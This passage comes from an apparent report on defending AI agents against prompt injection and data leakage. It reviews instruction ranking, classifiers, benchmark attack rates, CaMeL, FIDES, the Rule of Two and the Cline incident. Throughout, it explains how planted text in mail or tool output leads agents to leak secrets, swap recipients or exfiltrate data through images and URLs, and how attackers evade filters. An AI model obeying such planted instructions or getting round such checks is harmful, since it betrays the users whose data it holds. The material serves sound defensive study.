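Operators can control what leaves the system without finding the backdoor. Zhang and Pei recommend limiting search and web tools to approved sites and using software to flag outgoing requests that contain long unreadable strings or material from the agent's memory. They also recommend requiring separate permission before a single run of an agent can both read private memory and send requests to arbitrary addresses. They did not test these measures, but each would block a necessary step in their attack. The measures would also hinder prompt injection attacks on a model without a backdoor.

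The list of approved sites has to be short to be useful, so it will leave out some sites the assistant has good reason to visit. Ines's assistant looked for news of a road closure on a local paper's website that nobody at the firm would have thought to approve in advance. The block also has to be complete. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) warn in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that isolation must cover name lookups as well as ordinary connections.

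None of this stops a hosted provider from keeping what it receives. The firm relies largely on its contract for that, which can limit how long the provider stores prompts, who may read them and whether it may train on them. Short retention leaves less for a later intruder to find, but it doesn't help against one who reads prompts as they arrive, and the firm usually can't see whether the provider deletes anything. A firm could place its own bait credentials in a few prompts, as Dragos did, and watch for anyone using them. If someone did, the firm would know that its prompts had leaked, but the provider might still be keeping prompts even if nobody used the credentials.

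## Training and filtering against prompt injection: what tests show

Even without a backdoor, a model may follow an attacker's instructions hidden in a message, such as one from a haulier. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to rank the sources of its instructions and by adding classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. In tests, both reduce the number of successful attacks, but how much they help depends heavily on who designs the attacks and how many attempts the attacker gets.

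### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers train a language model to follow instructions using example conversations in which each piece of text has a role, such as the assistant maker's standing instructions or the user's request. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) explains that these examples give the maker's instructions priority over the user's, and the model learns to do the same. Developers can also rank text from tools below both. Ines's assistant should then put its maker's rules first and her request second, and give no authority to instructions in mail, table rows or web pages.

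Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. An attacking program plants an instruction in a mail or web page while the model works on a user's task. Training then reinforces the model's behaviour if it finished the task and ignored the planted instruction, and discourages it if it obeyed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this type of training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The model must also remain able to do legitimate work, because an assistant that refused every mail containing a request could not answer a complaint.

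Ranking instructions by source doesn't settle every case. Suppose the dairy's email asks for a copy of the reply to go to its accounts department. The request comes from an outsider, but Ines would probably want the assistant to follow it. She would not want the assistant to follow a request to send a copy to a stranger. Both requests have the same rank, so the model has to judge which one fits the job. Ines may also tell the assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's manual, which gives her authority to text she hasn't read.

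Ranking works only if the harness labels the text correctly, which Copilot's harness failed to do in SearchLeak. It also doesn't help against a planted falsehood that contains no instruction.

### Classifiers

A prompt injection classifier is usually a smaller model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It gives each text a score, and the harness blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. The harness can screen incoming mail and web pages this way, or the assistant's answers and tool calls. A check on outgoing text can look for the result of a successful attack, such as a customer's price in a web address, so it doesn't have to recognise the attacker's wording.

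A cruder filter uses perplexity, the measure of unpredictability that Souly and colleagues used to detect gibberish. For a text x of t tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a language model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Instructions disguised as codes or strings of odd characters tend to score high. A hostile request in normal office prose scores about the same as other mail, and wording of that sort got the EchoLeak email past Microsoft's classifier.

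The choice of threshold is a compromise. Suppose the pump manufacturer receives 1,000 emails a day, one of them hostile, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of hostile mail but wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine mail:

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

The assistant would then miss about ten genuine messages a day, perhaps including the dairy's complaint, to avoid a single attack. If the firm raised the threshold to let those messages through, more attacks would get through too.

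A classifier and a model trained to resist prompt injection can each stop attacks that the other misses. If the model follows 4 per cent of hostile emails and the classifier misses 10 per cent, 0.4 per cent get past both, assuming the failures are independent. That assumption is doubtful, since an email that reads like normal business may well get past both.

### Keeping a secret, with and without tools

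Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret string, told it to keep the string confidential, and counted a leak whenever the string appeared in an answer the attacker could see. This let them measure leaks without deciding which information is sensitive, which depends on the situation. A social security number, for example, may be proper to send to the tax authorities but not to an online shop. They reasoned that a model that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to do better with more complicated secrets.

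They first tested models alone, putting a random four-digit number in the standing instructions of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They then tried 14 attack techniques 100 times each, including translation, role-play and imitation of the markers that separate the roles in a conversation. The smaller model leaked the number in 14.6 per cent of attempts and the larger in 22.4 per cent. Neither leaked it in reply to 100 harmless questions, such as whether the model liked pineapple on pizza.

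The researchers then moved the secret into a tool (mail, notes, a calendar or cloud storage) and gave the model only that tool. The leak rate rose to 20.3 per cent for the smaller model and 63.0 per cent for the larger one, even though the attacker now had to get the agent to fetch the secret as well as reveal it. Two other models leaked the secret in 30.3 and 50.0 per cent of attempts.

Evertz and colleagues conclude that connecting a tool substantially increases leakage. That is probably right, but their comparison changed several things at once. The models with tools were versions trained for tool use, and the secret was no longer in the standing instructions. They also reworded the attacks to request the tool's contents, and fetching and reporting a file is a normal task for an assistant. In their introduction, they also state that tools raise the risk even without an attacker, but every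 trial with a single tool included an attack.

The single-tool test put the hostile text in the user's input, while a larger test put it in a tool, as in an indirect injection. The team built ten agents with access to all four tools and tried 20 arrangements of the secret and the hostile text, with 100 attempts for each. Every agent leaked the secret. In a separate demonstration, a planted email got two Llama models to find a file in Google Drive and email the password in it to the attacker in 198 of 200 attempts. The other two attempts failed because the models made mistakes in using the tools.

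Larger models were generally easier to attack, partly because the smallest ones often failed to use their tools. The researchers also tried five defences. Two marked off untrusted text with tags or random characters, and three were filters: a perplexity threshold, a classifier from Meta called PromptGuard, and a second language model acting as judge. Averaged over the five defences, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the model, and the most vulnerable agent still leaked in about 24 per cent of attempts. These averages don't show which defence worked best.

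All of this was a laboratory study of open models from 2024, and its rates don't describe the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Results for current models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later. In the company's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra withstood the attack in 99.79 per cent of queries, compared with 96.23 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from about one query in 27 to about one in 476.

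Models do better still against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99 per cent of these. GPT-5.6 Sol had already withstood about 99.95 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The figure for indirect attacks matters more for private data, because the person trying to get Ines's price list is usually not the user.

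A firm also can't assume that models in the same family resist prompt injection equally well. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra on direct attacks. On indirect attacks, it failed in 2.87 per cent of cases, nearly 14 times as often as Astra.

These scores may overstate how well the models resist attacks, since OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test them. For its jailbreak tests, the company took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, but it doesn't describe a similar precaution for prompt injection. It has also retired two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time, so a near-perfect score on familiar attacks is little evidence of resistance to new ones.

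Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to attack AI models. It tested Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards switched on, against 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026. The models worked as agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer, and the attackers' goals included stealing and destroying data. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

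OpenAI also gave agents a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Its staff repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs. Astra never followed them, though it interacted with the board in 27 per cent of its runs.

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, are mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but its scores in coding and computer use fell between those of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), which reviewed the system card, gives an attack success rate in coding of 0.41 per cent for Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, against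 an attacker that adapted its attempts and had 200 of them per scenario. Yet Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the card for playing down that the new model and its safeguards block injections less well. Both readings may be fair, since Fable 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8 in coding, but Mythos 5 did worse in coding and computer use than the better of the two earlier models.

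The success of a prompt injection attack can depend more on the type of work than on the model. VentureBeat compares two tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. A firm that relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an assistant that clicks through web pages.

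A model that resists attackers can still leak data by mistake. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.3 per cent of the relevant tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1 per cent. When the models were given a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8 per cent, while Astra's was little changed at 4.5 per cent. The tests were deliberately difficult, so mistakes should be less frequent in ordinary work.

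### FrontierBreach

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, compares models from many developers, including Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, on the same tasks. PromptArmor also reported the flaw in Atlassian's Rovo. The benchmark takes tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work assignments, and uses software to add attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

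PromptArmor used five attempts and set every model to medium reasoning effort. The table gives some of its results, with the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
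| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The ranges of neighbouring models at the top overlap, so the results don't firmly establish that GPT-6 Astra is safer than Fable 5.2. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is clearer, and the gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is very large. Choosing a different model can evidently prevent many attacks.

PromptArmor advertises that its attacks succeed more often against leading models than those of other benchmarks, and that no other known benchmark includes a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. High success rates also help it sell protection. The attacks are therefore selected for strength, and their success rates don't predict what share of hostile emails would succeed against Ines, but they do show that attacks exist that work on every model in the table.

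OpenAI's models appear in three of these tests, which makes it possible to see how much the result depends on the attacks.

| Test | How the rate counts attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's competition attacks | 15 per scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |
| FrontierBreach | Five attempts | 33.3% | 7.6% | 4-fold |

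The rates from the three tests are not comparable, because the tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts differ. Astra is considerably more resistant in all three, but the improvement is several times larger on the developer's own test than on the two outside tests, as one would expect if training against GPT-Red protects best against attacks like GPT-Red's. Gray Swan also counts one success in 15 attempts the same as ten, which can hide part of the gap between the models.

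### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attack on Ines's assistant succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, meaning that earlier results don't change the odds. The attacker fails once with probability 0.99 and fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99^100. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An attacker can send 100 emails in a few minutes. Even at Astra's rate of 0.21 per cent, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 19 per cent of the time.

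Readers therefore need to know whether a published rate measures single attempts or whole scenarios. If Fable 5's 0.41 per cent is the success rate for a single attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56 per cent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, it already accounts for repetition and the model is much safer.

Real attempts are seldom independent, however, because some tasks are easier to attack than others, and sending the same text again may produce the same refusal. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one task in 100 and never on the other 99. Its average success rate would still be 1 per cent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task would be no more likely to succeed than one.

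The computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how large this effect can be. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, so 200 independent attempts would have been practically certain to succeed. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, which eight independent attempts would have reached:

1 − 0.822^8 ≈ 79%

Some scenarios resisted attacks for much longer than the average rate suggests. Added safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent. That is a real improvement, but a firm would still be at high risk from an attacker who could try 200 times.

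Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt gets better over time, as happened in the CoSnitch research. The formula would then underestimate the danger.

### Attackers who adapt, and the developers' reply

In 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence broke most of the twelve published defences they tested. Many of them had looked strong against a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan's test of Astra has a similar limitation because its attacks came from competitions held months before the model's release. Participants who could practise on Astra itself would probably find more effective attacks.

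Developers reply that training and filtering still raise the attacker's cost. OpenAI makes this case for the classifiers in its products, which it says make jailbreaks much more difficult. For injection, the cost can be estimated roughly from the failure rates. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 1/p attempts for one success, where p is the success rate of a single attempt:

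1 ÷ 0.0377 ≈ 27

1 ÷ 0.0021 ≈ 476

On OpenAI's own test, an attacker would thus have to do about 18 times as much work against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. This should discourage people who send the same crude text to thousands of targets, the kind of attack Google mostly found on the public web. Repeated attempts are also easier to notice than a single one, and a provider can close the account of someone who keeps testing its filters.

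This argument is weaker against an attacker who wants a particular company's data and practises on their own subscription first. The victim then receives one email that the attacker has already tested, so the average success rate of the 475 discarded versions no longer matters. Only the provider has a chance of noticing the practice. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can practise unnoticed, though the resulting attack may not work on a different model.

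How much protection is enough therefore depends on what the assistant can reach. A failure rate of 0.21 per cent may be acceptable for an assistant that reads canteen menus and public news. If it can read every customer's contract, a competitor would readily make a few hundred attempts to get one through. The firm then needs protection that still works when the model follows an injected instruction, which designs such as CaMeL aim to provide.

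## Designs that limit what a deceived model can do

CaMeL is one of a group of designs that assume an attacker will sometimes deceive the model. These designs put limits on what the model can do in the ordinary software around it, where planted text can't change them, much as a database applies its permissions to every query. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* warns, much as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre does, that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker who plants text.

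### CaMeL, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published CaMeL in March 2025. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a planning model chooses the actions but never reads mail or web pages, and a quarantined model reads them but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, describes the interpreter that CaMeL adds. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the plan. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those tags against written rules before each tool call.

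Suppose Ines types "send the report to the address in Bob's email".

1. The planning model receives her request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program: find Bob's email, get an address out of it, fetch the report, send the report to that address.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches Bob's email, which it tags as coming from Bob.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address under a name, with a tag showing that it came from Bob's email. The planning model can use the name in its program but never reads the text behind it.
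4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the rule for outgoing mail. The rule might require that the recipient already has permission to read the report. If so, the report goes out. If not, the interpreter stops or asks Ines.

Suppose someone has hidden a passage in Bob's email that asks for the dairy's contract. The quarantined model may be deceived, but it has no tool for fetching contracts, and the program has no step that fetches one. The worst the model can do is return something other than Bob's address.

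An attacker can still exploit that, because the passage could supply the attacker's own address. The program would then run as planned, but with the wrong recipient. Only the rule in step 4 can prevent this, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL's checks block. The protection comes from the report's list of permitted readers. A rule that checked only where the address came from could not distinguish the legitimate request from the attack, since both take the address from Bob's email.

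### The guarantee and its price

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee, control-flow integrity, to mean that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can decide which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. The interpreter also enforces the operator's rules on every tool call, but this protection is only as good as the rules.

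CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its interpreter tracks every value correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's developers call such a proof a "crucial direction" for further work.

Most measurements of CaMeL's drawbacks use *AgentDojo*, a test environment with 629 security cases and 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email, using a bank account and booking travel. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its published figures with their own measurement of an unprotected agent. *AgentSys* (2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026) ran CaMeL on smaller models.

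| Source | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success rate with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| *AutoDojo* (three of the four task groups) | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

In another run, for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar's team and the developers of AgentSys and SecureClaw all promote their own defences, so they have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. But in all their results, CaMeL stops nearly every attack in this test, and the agent finishes far fewer tasks than it does without CaMeL.

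The loss has two causes. The first is that the planning model has to write its program without seeing any tool results, which is hard for a weak model. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect with the rules switched off, on a different set of 112 professional tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description for CaMeL to work at all, because the planning model can't look at a result and adapt.

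The rules also reduce the number of tasks the system completes. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 66.7 per cent of them without rules and 37.5 per cent with them. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are wide. A stronger model helps with blind planning, but it can't complete a task that the rules forbid.

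In its developers' tests, CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent, which nearly triples the cost of running the model.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL has no way to check whether the text it handles is true. If Ines asks for a summary of the dairy's complaint, a planted passage can falsify the summary without changing the plan. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation exploited the same problem. The user asked the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had rewritten the document. CaMeL's developers consider this case outside the design's scope. Garby's team, which built a different system, encountered the same attack and regards it as a limit of all defences that track where data comes from. This seems right, because the user has told the agent to obey the document.

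CaMeL depends heavily on its rules, which someone has to write for every tool. They must be strict enough to stop a swapped address without blocking legitimate work. Without rules, even the fixed plan can fail. In one of the banking tests, the user asked the model to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file using the available tools, so an attacker who wrote the file could control what the program did, which CaMeL is supposed to prevent.

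Information can also escape through a side channel, when someone infers a secret from how a system behaves. If an agent sends a message only when an account is overdrawn, its arrival reveals the account's state, whatever the message contains. CaMeL catches the simplest cases. Garby and colleagues studied the code and found cases that CaMeL misses, including one in the software that restarts a failed program, which runs outside the interpreter. A programmer could repair these flaws, but a proof covering the whole system would also rule out similar ones that nobody has found.

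When a rule blocks an action, CaMeL can prompt the user to approve it. This brings back the approval fatigue that Supabase described, though the questions are fewer and better. In the example above, Ines would have to notice that the address on her screen isn't Bob's.

A less obvious gap appears when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a laboratory system in which one agent coordinated two others, one that read a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. Each agent ran CaMeL separately, without additional rules. A planted entry in the database still caused the system to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent had handled the entry as untrusted data but included a summary of it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as its user's instructions.

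The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents in separate fields and keeps the tags attached. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all of the successful attacks on unprotected agents were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so this test can no longer measure how much protection CaMeL would add to the strongest models.

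### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. A result takes the strictest labels of everything that went into it, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a set of rules. This is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

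It can close a gap that database permissions left open at Ines's firm, where the dairy's email could get her agent to put the brewery's discount in the reply. Only people who may read both sources may read the result:

{Ines, dairy} ∩ {Ines, brewery} = {Ines}

The dairy isn't in the result, so the system blocks the reply or asks Ines. A reply containing the dairy's own discount would pass if someone had listed the dairy as a permitted reader of its own record.

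FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in that it plans one step at a time and can adjust to what it finds, whereas CaMeL writes a complete program before it reads anything. FIDES hides text from the planning model only if reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. If the agent needs a fact from hidden text, a quarantined model supplies it in a fixed form, such as yes or no, so an attacker can pass little through the answer.

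With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. No planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, did so without them. With the rules enforced on both agents, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1. Because both agents were restricted, these results don't show that protection leaves task completion unaffected. With the checks switched off, FIDES's extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3 per cent.

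Labels can also be too restrictive. Once an agent reads a stranger's email directly, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, including steps unrelated to the email.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* treats CaMeL as one of six ways to build an agent. All six are meant to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

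| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little, because planted text never reaches the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools judges each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get the planted document itself misjudged |
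| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted text only by name | Change the text behind the name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, but not the wording of the answer |

The patterns suit different jobs. A chatbot that only sends customers a link to their latest order can use an action selector and needs no interpreter. Map-reduce would let Ines's assistant sort a thousand supplier emails into invoices and other mail. An attacker could trick the assistant into filing a hostile email as an invoice, but could get the same result by attaching a fake invoice.

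### Successors and products

Several 2026 designs are meant to prove more than CaMeL can, or to prove it earlier. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans are written in Python, which makes them hard to check before they run. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) therefore have the agent write in Haskell and Scala, whose compilers can reject a program that breaks a rule. CaMeLoT also checks plans before they run.

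Garby's team went further and built Randori, an agent with a machine-checked central guarantee. With its rules on and GPT-5.2 as its model, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks, about the same as CaMeL with its rules off. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and both were variants of the rewritten payment document. Randori first tries out its program in an artificial copy of the environment, where nothing it reads comes from an attacker. It can also declare in advance that it will trust particular data. This flexibility let the two attacks through, but the two models that the team retested without it completed fewer tasks.

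Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had become an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The developer has to label each source of data. The toolkit treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can disable the protection without anyone noticing. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be stricter.

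GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support too, and GitHub's MCP server can label the material it returns as untrusted if it comes from a public code repository and trusted if it comes from a private one. Assuming that private data can be trusted would have failed against the Supabase attack, in which a stranger's support ticket was stored in a private database table.

Google has borrowed from CaMeL more loosely. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes and can veto it. The reviewer receives a description of the action but no web content, so a hostile page can't insert instructions into its input directly. The reviewer can still misjudge an action, and Chrome backs it up with firmer limits. For instance, software restricts the web addresses the agent composes to known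 public ones, which blocks a common exfiltration route. Google Cloud describes the same reviewer for business users.

Other products watch the agent as a whole. In October 2026 Microsoft announced features that rate each agent's risk and can stop it from making changes, call in a person or shut it down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*). These controls can limit the damage from a deceived agent, but they depend on detecting that something is wrong.

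### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule requires no interpreter or labels, and a developer can apply it by reading a list of the agent's tools, without testing the model.

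For a mail assistant, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, keeping the assistant away from private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message. Suppose Ines's firm chooses a strict form of the last option and doesn't let her assistant send anything. The assistant can still read outside mail and internal files, so it has two of the properties and passes.

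It takes care to establish that an assistant lacks the third property, the ability to send data out. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image even though Copilot couldn't send email. An assistant that shows outside images, opens web addresses or saves files that a server later processes can send data out, even if none of its listed tools is meant for that. Microsoft's researchers therefore treat a link to any unapproved site as a public channel. Saved notes also matter because they affect the next session, when the assistant may have different tools.

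If the firm closes all these routes, the haulier's hidden passage can no longer cause the price list to be sent anywhere, but it can still affect what Ines reads. The assistant might put the brewery's discount into a draft for the dairy, and Ines might send it without checking every figure. The assistant might also tell her that the firm had promised the dairy a refund. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer, the agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions.

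Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule restricts what agents can do, and that human approval shifts the burden to users, who are known to be bad at approving actions. Both points are fair, and Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly and that the rule suits agents running in the background poorly. Accepting only trusted senders also has a weakness, because a trusted sender can forward someone else's message, as the dairy, a trusted customer, did with the haulier's.

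The rule still helps a firm quickly identify dangerous agents. But it treats a session as a single unit, so an agent that has read one outside email and one confidential file may not send any message unsupervised. FIDES tracks the data that went into each message, so it can let a harmless one through.

### Can useful agents accept these limits?

The design-patterns paper considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. It recommends building narrower agents instead.

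The strongest support for this view comes from tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do list. The agent can't plan this work without reading the list, so an outsider who can add to the list can choose what the agent does. Strict isolation blocks this attack, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

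These designs are harder to apply to agents that work in less predictable environments. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model had to plan for every window and pop-up in advance, so its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also steer them between branches, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice that the plan already told the agent to click. Written rules do little to prevent this, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

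*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL's rules on agents that type commands into a computer. The simplified rules did not measurably reduce successful attacks, while a defence built into the model did. The test left out CaMeL's interpreter and its quarantined model, so the result is stronger evidence against the simplified version than against CaMeL itself.

Defenders of these designs can argue that some of the drawbacks are shrinking. Stronger models are better at planning without seeing the data, and Randori with its rules on matched CaMeL with its rules off. Defenders can also question the comparison with unprotected agents. According to Garby and colleagues, the Haskell system's developers found that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". An unprotected agent gets credit for completing those tasks, although a careful company might not want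 an agent to complete them.

A simpler defence might make such strict designs unnecessary. Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed a model between the agent and its tools to remove suspicious instructions from whatever the tools returned. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this stopped every attack and the agent still completed 74 per cent of its tasks, compared with 54 per cent for CaMeL. But they conclude that the existing tests contain weak attacks and flawed scoring, and that a simple defence can score perfectly on them. A filter of this kind offers no assurance against an attack that nobody has tried yet, which is the main reason to accept CaMeL's lower completion rate.

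Much routine office work could fit within the limits, including most of Ines's original request. A planning model needs only her words to plan to fetch the dairy's mail, look up the dairy's record and draft a reply. It could not plan the search for a road closure, because only the haulier's message mentioned one. The quarantined model could supply the search terms, but they would come from private mail and go to an outside service, so the system would need Ines's approval. Approving the search would take her a few seconds, and refusing it would leave one sentence out of the reply.

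If a user asked the assistant to handle her whole inbox while she was on holiday, nearly every step would depend on what strangers had written, and nobody would be there to approve exceptions. No design tested so far allows that much freedom while firmly guaranteeing security. A company that wants such an agent has to keep it away from data it can't risk losing, or accept that someone may eventually trick the agent.

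## What the cases have in common, and whether this is a separate field

CaMeL and similar designs protect data when someone deceives a model. They would not have helped Drift's customers, because the intruder used stolen tokens and did not go through a model. A company has to decide which danger to guard against first. A February 2026 break-in at Cline, which makes a coding agent, seems to have combined the two.

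### The Cline break-in

In December 2025, Cline set up an automated job on GitHub in which Claude read each new problem report and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that a report's title could therefore trick Claude into running an attacker's code. The job had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could plant files there for the publishing job to load, and so gain access to that job's tokens.

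The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the job within 30 minutes. While replacing its publishing tokens, the company deleted the wrong one. The management page listed no active tokens, so nobody noticed. Eight days later, someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. It was available for about eight hours. According to Cline, the version contained no malicious code and nobody took any user data.

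### Ten cases compared

| Case | Failed first | Then crossed | Was a model deceived? | Evidence | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Agent | Data, client | Yes | Flaw in a product | Blocking relayed requests to unapproved servers |
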